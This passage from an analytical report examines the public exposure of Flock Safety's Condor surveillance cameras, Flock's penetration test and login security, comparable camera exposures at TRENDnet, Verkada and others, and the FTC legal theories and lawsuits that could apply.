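In one case of improper login sharing, a federal Drug Enforcement Administration officer ran searches through the account of a detective in Palos Heights, Illinois. The detective confirmed that members of their joint task force commonly used his login. The detective's department turned on multi-factor authentication only after a 404 Media reporter identified the sharing.

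The malware described in the letter steals passwords from infected computers, so the thefts are not evidence that anyone broke into Flock. Flock was responsible for letting police accounts operate without a second check. The lawmakers argued that this was probably an unfair business practice and cited four earlier FTC cases, including ones against Uber and the alcohol delivery company Drizly.

Flock answered that multi-factor authentication had been the default for new customers since November 2024 and that 97% of its police customers had enabled it, according to Apostol, in *Stolen Police Logins Raise Flock Safety Surveillance Camera Security Concerns*. The letter puts the number of police departments using Flock at more than 5,000. On that figure, the remaining 3% would be about:

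5,000 × 0.03 = 150 departments

That is a small share, but the risk extended beyond those departments' own cameras. About 75% of police customers had joined Flock's national search tool, so someone who stole one unprotected account might have been able to look up vehicles across the country.

The FTC did not respond to Smalley's request for comment for *Lawmakers ask FTC to probe Flock Safety's cybersecurity practices*. Flock later made multi-factor authentication mandatory, as the lawmakers wanted. It announced the change in August 2026 and applied it to all users by 1 September, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026).

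The letter is about license plate data, but officers watch Condor video by signing in to FlockOS, so someone with a stolen password might be able to watch the department's cameras too. Requiring a second check at sign-in would not have prevented the December exposure, because visitors to the diagnostic page did not need an account.

### The Bishop Fox test

The penetration test Flock commissioned for 2026 is more relevant to Condor because it included PTZ cameras. Castaldo writes that the security firm Bishop Fox ran it from 12 January to 27 March. The testers also examined plate readers, gunshot detectors, compute boxes, mobile apps and Flock's cloud. They had the source code and system designs, which can reveal flaws an outsider would miss.

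Bishop Fox found 36 issues, including two critical and seven high-severity ones. Castaldo reported in September that Flock had fixed all nine and that Bishop Fox had verified the repairs. His figures for the less serious findings are harder to follow:

| Severity | Found | Fixed by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| High | 7 | 7 |
| Medium | 16 | 13, plus 2 partly fixed |
| Low | 3 | 3 |
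| Sum of these findings | 28 | 25 |
| Total that Flock gives | 36 | 24 |

The severity list leaves out eight findings. They may be minor observations that the testers did not rate, which are common in such reports. The list also contains 25 repairs, while Flock's total is 24. That total counts only repairs that Bishop Fox confirmed, so the extra repair may still have been waiting for confirmation. Castaldo does not explain either difference.

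The unrepaired medium-severity finding concerns an old version of Android on Flock's first generation of plate readers. Van Pelt points out that neither Google nor the chip maker has supported that version since 2021. Castaldo replies that Flock's engineers write their own security patches and that new hardware is unnecessary. This could work if Flock keeps up with the patches, but the finding is not directly relevant to Condor.

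Castaldo does not say which product each of the other findings affected. Either critical flaw could have been in a PTZ camera, or both could have been in a phone app or the cloud. Customers can download the full report and the retest results, so a city with Condor cameras can check, but its residents can't unless officials release the documents.

It is also unclear from the public summary whether Bishop Fox examined the diagnostic page. If it did, it may have seen a safer version than the one Jordan found. Flock had taken the open pages off the internet before testing began, and it added the login at some point before Castaldo's post of 27 March. A good result would be reassuring about current cameras but would be weak evidence of how secure they were in December.

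The nine serious findings show that the Condor login was not the only important weakness in Flock's products. Castaldo is right that a useful test should find problems, and an examination this broad would probably find some at most companies. Flock also deserves credit for repairing the serious ones and having the testers check its work. That is better evidence than the company's earlier assurances about Gaines's findings, although the public has only Flock's account of the results.

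The test also makes Castaldo's March post look too confident. In the post, published on the last day of testing, he wrote that recent public claims came with "no evidence of risk to customer data or systems". He may not have seen the final report by then, but his own testers found two critical flaws during the test, even if those were unrelated to the claims he was answering.

Van Pelt questions Bishop Fox's independence because Will Lin, who co-founded the group Security Tinkerers with Castaldo, sits on its board. If that is correct, Flock should have mentioned it when presenting the test as independent. But the connection is weak evidence that the testers were lenient, since they reported nine serious problems to Flock, which was paying them.

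*Holding Ourselves to the Highest Standard to Protect Community Data* (Castaldo, 2026) describes continuous testing of every Flock product, so more results may follow. To support its claim that the Condor failure was isolated, Flock could ask Bishop Fox to check every device for pages that can be opened without a login and publish that part of the results.

### Reporting flaws after August 2026

On 13 August 2026, Flock also announced a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure program through which researchers can report flaws (Langley, 2026). Security Management's *Clocking Flock* lists the program among several changes Flock made after months of public criticism, most of it about misuse of plate readers.

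Castaldo wrote that Gaines's plate reader was outside the scope of Flock's existing paid program, although the company offered to review his findings. The new program would be an improvement if it covers secondhand equipment and devices found open on the internet.

Jordan's main worry was that Flock might sue, so a clear promise not to take legal action over careful research would probably do more to encourage an early warning than adding another way to submit a report. Even with such a warning, Flock would have been relying on a stranger to notice that its cameras were public.

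## How the case compares with other exposed cameras

The exposed Condors were a tiny fraction of the cameras that anyone can watch online. *Bitsight Identifies Thousands of Security Cameras Openly Accessible on the Internet* (Cruz, 2025) reported more than 40,000 worldwide, about 14,000 (35%) of them in the United States. The FTC has acted against other camera companies over security failures, including TRENDnet and Verkada, but no regulator or court appears to have taken up the Condor exposure.

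### What the count includes

Bitsight, a security company that sells monitoring for such exposures, scanned the entire internet for cameras that offer their pictures through a web page or a common type of video stream. Japan came second with about 7,000 cameras, followed by Austria, Czechia and South Korea with about 2,000 each, according to Security Magazine's *40,000 IoT Security Cameras Are Exposed Online*.

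Security Magazine reports that one group of the cameras was completely open, sometimes including the administrative pages, while another had a login but provided still images without it. Cruz's description, "No passwords. No protections," seems too strong for some of the cameras.

The total also includes some cameras that are public on purpose. Cruz mentions people who stream beaches and birdhouses, but does not estimate how many such cameras there are. The worrying examples include feeds showing living rooms, office whiteboards, factory floors and passengers on public transportation.

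The figure of 40,000 may be an undercount, because a scan misses any camera that is offline at the time and researchers can miss cameras they do not recognize. Cruz calls the figure "probably just the tip of the iceberg" for a different reason, which is that opening such a camera usually takes only a web browser. That is a good reason to worry about misuse, but it does not show that more cameras are exposed.

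If about 14,000 cameras were still exposed in the United States in December 2025, 60 Condors would have been about 0.4% of them. The number of cameras therefore can't explain why the case drew so much attention.

The survey does support one of Koebler and Jordan's arguments, that people with bad intentions look for open cameras. Bitsight's researchers found criminals on dark web forums discussing how to find and abuse them, and some were selling access. Nothing in Cruz's account suggests that these criminals had found a Condor.

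### Earlier cases

Three earlier cases show how differently strangers can end up watching someone else's cameras:

| Case | Cameras | Cause | What outsiders could see | Who revealed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRENDnet, 2012 | Nearly 700 feeds | Faulty software, including a password setting | Inside homes | A hacker | FTC order, 20 years of outside assessments |
| Police plate readers, 2015 | More than 100 | Web pages open to anyone | In the worst cases, live video and control panels | EFF | Veto of a Louisiana program, by EFF's account |
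| Verkada, 2021 | Over 150,000 within reach, thousands accessed | Break-in after a mistake during a server update | Hospitals, clinics and cells, live and recorded | The intruder | FTC case, security program with outside audits |
| Condor, 2025 | At least 60 | Network change, and no login | Streets, parks and playgrounds, live and recorded | Jordan, Gaines and 404 Media | Repairs and notices to customers |

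The TRENDnet case most resembles Flock's in how the cameras were exposed. TRENDnet sold cameras for uses from home security to baby monitoring. The FTC alleged that from at least April 2010 the company had failed to design and test its software properly, including the setting for whether a camera required a password. In January 2012 a hacker exploited the flaw and made it public. Hackers later posted links to the live feeds, which showed babies asleep in cribs and adults going about their day.

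The figure of nearly 700 slightly overstates the number of people affected. *FTC Settles Action Against Seller of Internet Cameras*, a case summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, notes that some owners had deliberately made their feeds public.

TRENDnet posted a fix on its website and then had to persuade camera owners to download it. Flock could close the Condor pages without asking its customers to do anything, which is an advantage of central management. But central management also means that one mistake can expose cameras in several states at once, and a city has little chance of noticing.

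The 2015 case is closer to Condor in whose cameras were open. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, learned that year that more than a hundred plate readers were online, often through web pages that anyone could open. It traced some of them to five agencies:

- the sheriff's offices of St. Tammany and Jefferson parishes in Louisiana
- the police in Kenner, Louisiana
- the police in Hialeah, Florida
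- the University of Southern California's public safety department

PIPS, a manufacturer then owned by 3M, made most of the vulnerable license plate readers, according to Engadget's *License plate readers can be a security nightmare* (2015). Some exposed much more information than others.

The 2015 findings may have had a political effect. EFF later wrote that, after its report, Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, vetoed a statewide plate reader program. In his veto message, Jindal warned about making private information available "beyond the scope of law enforcement". But the passage EFF quotes does not mention cameras open to the public, so it is uncertain how much the findings influenced him.

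News reports in January 2025, less than a year before the Condor story, described Motorola license plate readers that the researcher Matt Brown had found streaming to the open internet. Brown said that not all of the company's readers were exposed. In 404 Media's *Researcher Turns Insecure License Plate Cameras Into Open Source Surveillance Tool*, Motorola said it was working with affected customers to restore its recommended settings and promised a software update with further protections.

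In its reply, Motorola attributed at least part of the problem to how customers had set up their equipment. That explanation would be hard to apply to Condor, because the diagnostic page was a tool for Flock's own technicians, and a police department might not have known it existed.

A year earlier, the US government's cybersecurity agency had warned about separate flaws in Motorola's Vigilant plate readers. EFF writes that someone who connected to one could watch live video, control the camera or disable it. Motorola says it has mitigated those flaws. Nobody has published comparable evidence of outside control of Condor cameras.

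Police plate reader cameras had appeared on the open internet ten years earlier and again that January, and Flock should have taken both cases as a warning.

### The Verkada break-in

Verkada sells security cameras that customers manage through an online platform. The person who entered its system in March 2021 got past security measures, unlike the people who watched the Condor feeds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) alleges that Verkada failed to take proper precautions during a scheduled update to a customer support server. The intruder then gained an account with the highest level of access.

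That account gave access to more than 150,000 live cameras, at least 2,500 times the number of Condors that 404 Media counted. The intruder viewed patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, children playing, and prisoners in their cells. They also copied recorded video, floor plans and customers' Wi-Fi credentials, and ran commands on some cameras.

Like the Condor exposure, the Verkada break-in became public through the press. The intruder looked around for hours before telling journalists, and the company did not know until a news outlet asked for comment.

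Verkada's internal investigation found that the intruder had accessed thousands of cameras and watched some for more than 90 minutes. Flock has not released any figures on visitors to the exposed Condor pages, and it may not have the records to produce them.

In December 2020 an attacker got into another Verkada server after an employee failed to restore the original security settings. A forensic firm could not determine whether the attacker had taken any data, because Verkada had not kept adequate logs. If Flock's logs are similarly poor, the company may never be able to tell cities who watched their cameras.

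### What sets Condor apart

The Condor exposure combined public customers, automatic tracking of people and a month of recordings. Each had appeared in at least one earlier case, but Condor was the only case in which a stranger could access a system with all three without breaking in.

Public customers matter because residents can't easily opt out of being filmed. The owner of a TRENDnet camera could unplug it, while someone walking through a park has no say over the city's cameras and may not know they are there. Police also owned many of the plate readers that EFF found, but those were built to photograph vehicles.

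The Condor's software automatically tracked people and zoomed in on them, so strangers watching the exposed feeds saw close-ups without controlling the lens. A fixed camera would have shown them only what was in front of it.

Verkada's software had a feature called "People Analytics" that let users search recorded images by clothing color, gender or face, and the intruder used it. No one has reported a search like that on the Condor pages, where a visitor would have had to look through the recordings by eye.

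Condor's exposed archive of recorded video is the clearest difference from the TRENDnet case, where hackers posted links to live feeds and viewers could see an event only if they were watching when it happened. The intruder in the Verkada case had also taken recorded video, so Condor was not the first case in which outsiders reached an archive.

The Condor exposure was less serious than the Verkada and TRENDnet exposures in terms of what the cameras filmed. Footage of a hospital bed or a child's bedroom is usually more intimate than footage of a parking lot. The playground feeds and the mental health check in Cedar Rapids narrow that difference but do not remove it.

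### The legal basis for the FTC's cases

The FTC enforces a federal law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It can apply the law to camera security in two ways.

A company acts deceptively if it makes a false or misleading claim about something that matters to customers. TRENDnet called its cameras "secure". Verkada promised "best-in-class data security tools" in its privacy policy, but according to the FTC it did not require unique and complex passwords or adequately encrypt customer data. A deception charge depends on what the company said, so it would be harder to bring against a firm that had poor security but made no promises about it.

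A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. *US Govt Punishes IP Camera Manufacturer Trendnet*, from the surveillance trade site IPVM, quotes the FTC's test for unfairness from the complaint. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

In the Verkada complaint, the government applied the test to both the businesses that bought cameras and the people the cameras filmed. It argued that the businesses could not have known about the weak security and that most of the people filmed did not know Verkada's cameras were there. It also argued that well-known and fairly cheap measures, such as training engineers to change settings safely, would have prevented the breach or limited its effects.

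Treating the people filmed as consumers matters for surveillance cameras because those people have no contract with the manufacturer. The complaint counted the invasion of their privacy as an injury in itself, but it emphasized sensitive places such as hospital rooms and schools. Neither that case nor TRENDnet's settles whether exposing footage of a street or park would also count as an injury. Flock's argument that its cameras showed only public places would bear directly on that question.

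Flock's earlier security assurances, including Langley's claim that nobody had ever hacked the company, would be relevant to a deception case. A regulator would have to establish what each statement covered and whether it was misleading when Flock made it. Some concerned the cloud or plate readers rather than Condor.

TRENDnet and Verkada both settled, so neither case tested these theories at trial. TRENDnet agreed to its order without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC (2014) approved the final order by four votes to none. The order required the company to notify customers, give them two years of free technical support and pay for an outside security assessment every two years for 20 years.

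Verkada agreed to set up a security program with outside audits and to stop misrepresenting its security. It also agreed to pay a $2.95 million penalty for marketing emails that broke federal spam rules, not for the cameras. The commissioners had voted 5–0 to refer the case to the Justice Department. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the settlement and referred to Verkada's "allegedly unreasonable data security practices".

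### Action over the Condor exposure

As of early December 2026, no regulator, state attorney general or private plaintiff is publicly known to have brought a case specifically over the exposed Condor cameras. Flock faces many other legal challenges, nearly all of them about license plate data.

Wyden and Krishnamoorthi had asked the FTC to act over stolen passwords, but that was before anyone had reported the open cameras.

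Several officials opened inquiries in the second half of 2026:

- Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri began an investigation on 26 August and demanded documents by 8 September. The letter in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026) discusses data collection, police misuse and false alerts, but not the Condor exposure.
- Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a statewide review a day later. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Attorney general launches review of Flock, privacy concerns*, reports that Mayes cited documented misuse and privacy rights.
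- South Carolina's attorney general, Alan Wilson, asked Flock about its privacy and safety policies, according to WTMA's *SC Attorney General Alan Wilson sends letter seeking answers on Flock* (2026). Questions that broad could cover exposed cameras, but the station does not mention them.

Private plaintiffs have been more active, suing Flock 23 times in federal court by August 2026, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*. A consolidated case in California began with a claim that Flock broke a state law on sharing license plate data.

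Later suits have mostly concerned how police use the system. Law360's *Cop Pitches Nationwide Class In Flock Privacy Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action in Georgia over privacy and improper tracking. Torpey's *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him* (2026) reports another Georgia case, in which a man accuses sheriff's deputies of searching for his car while he was suing the sheriff. Torpey's *Colorado Woman Sues Flock After Cameras Used in False Package-Theft Accusation* (2026) covers a Colorado woman's suit over a plate reader match that led police to wrongly accuse her of stealing a package.

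On 25 November, five California drivers filed the suit most relevant to security. Richards (2026) reports in *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* that they accuse Flock of negligence, partly for failing to keep data secure. They object that the company did not require a second check at login until August 2026. But the proposed class consists of people whose plate data Flock made accessible to federal or out-of-state agencies, so being filmed by a Condor on a bike path would not by itself make someone a member.

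With so many suits pending, one of the complaints may cite the open cameras as an example of poor security, but that would differ from a claim on behalf of the people filmed. Such a claim would also be difficult in practice, because few of those people know that strangers could watch them, and Flock has not published a list of places and dates.

The lack of a known FTC case is weak evidence about what the agency thinks, because the FTC usually keeps investigations confidential and can take years to act. The TRENDnet settlement came 20 months after the hacker revealed the flaw, and the government filed the Verkada complaint almost three and a half years after the break-in. The Condor exposure has been public for less than a year.
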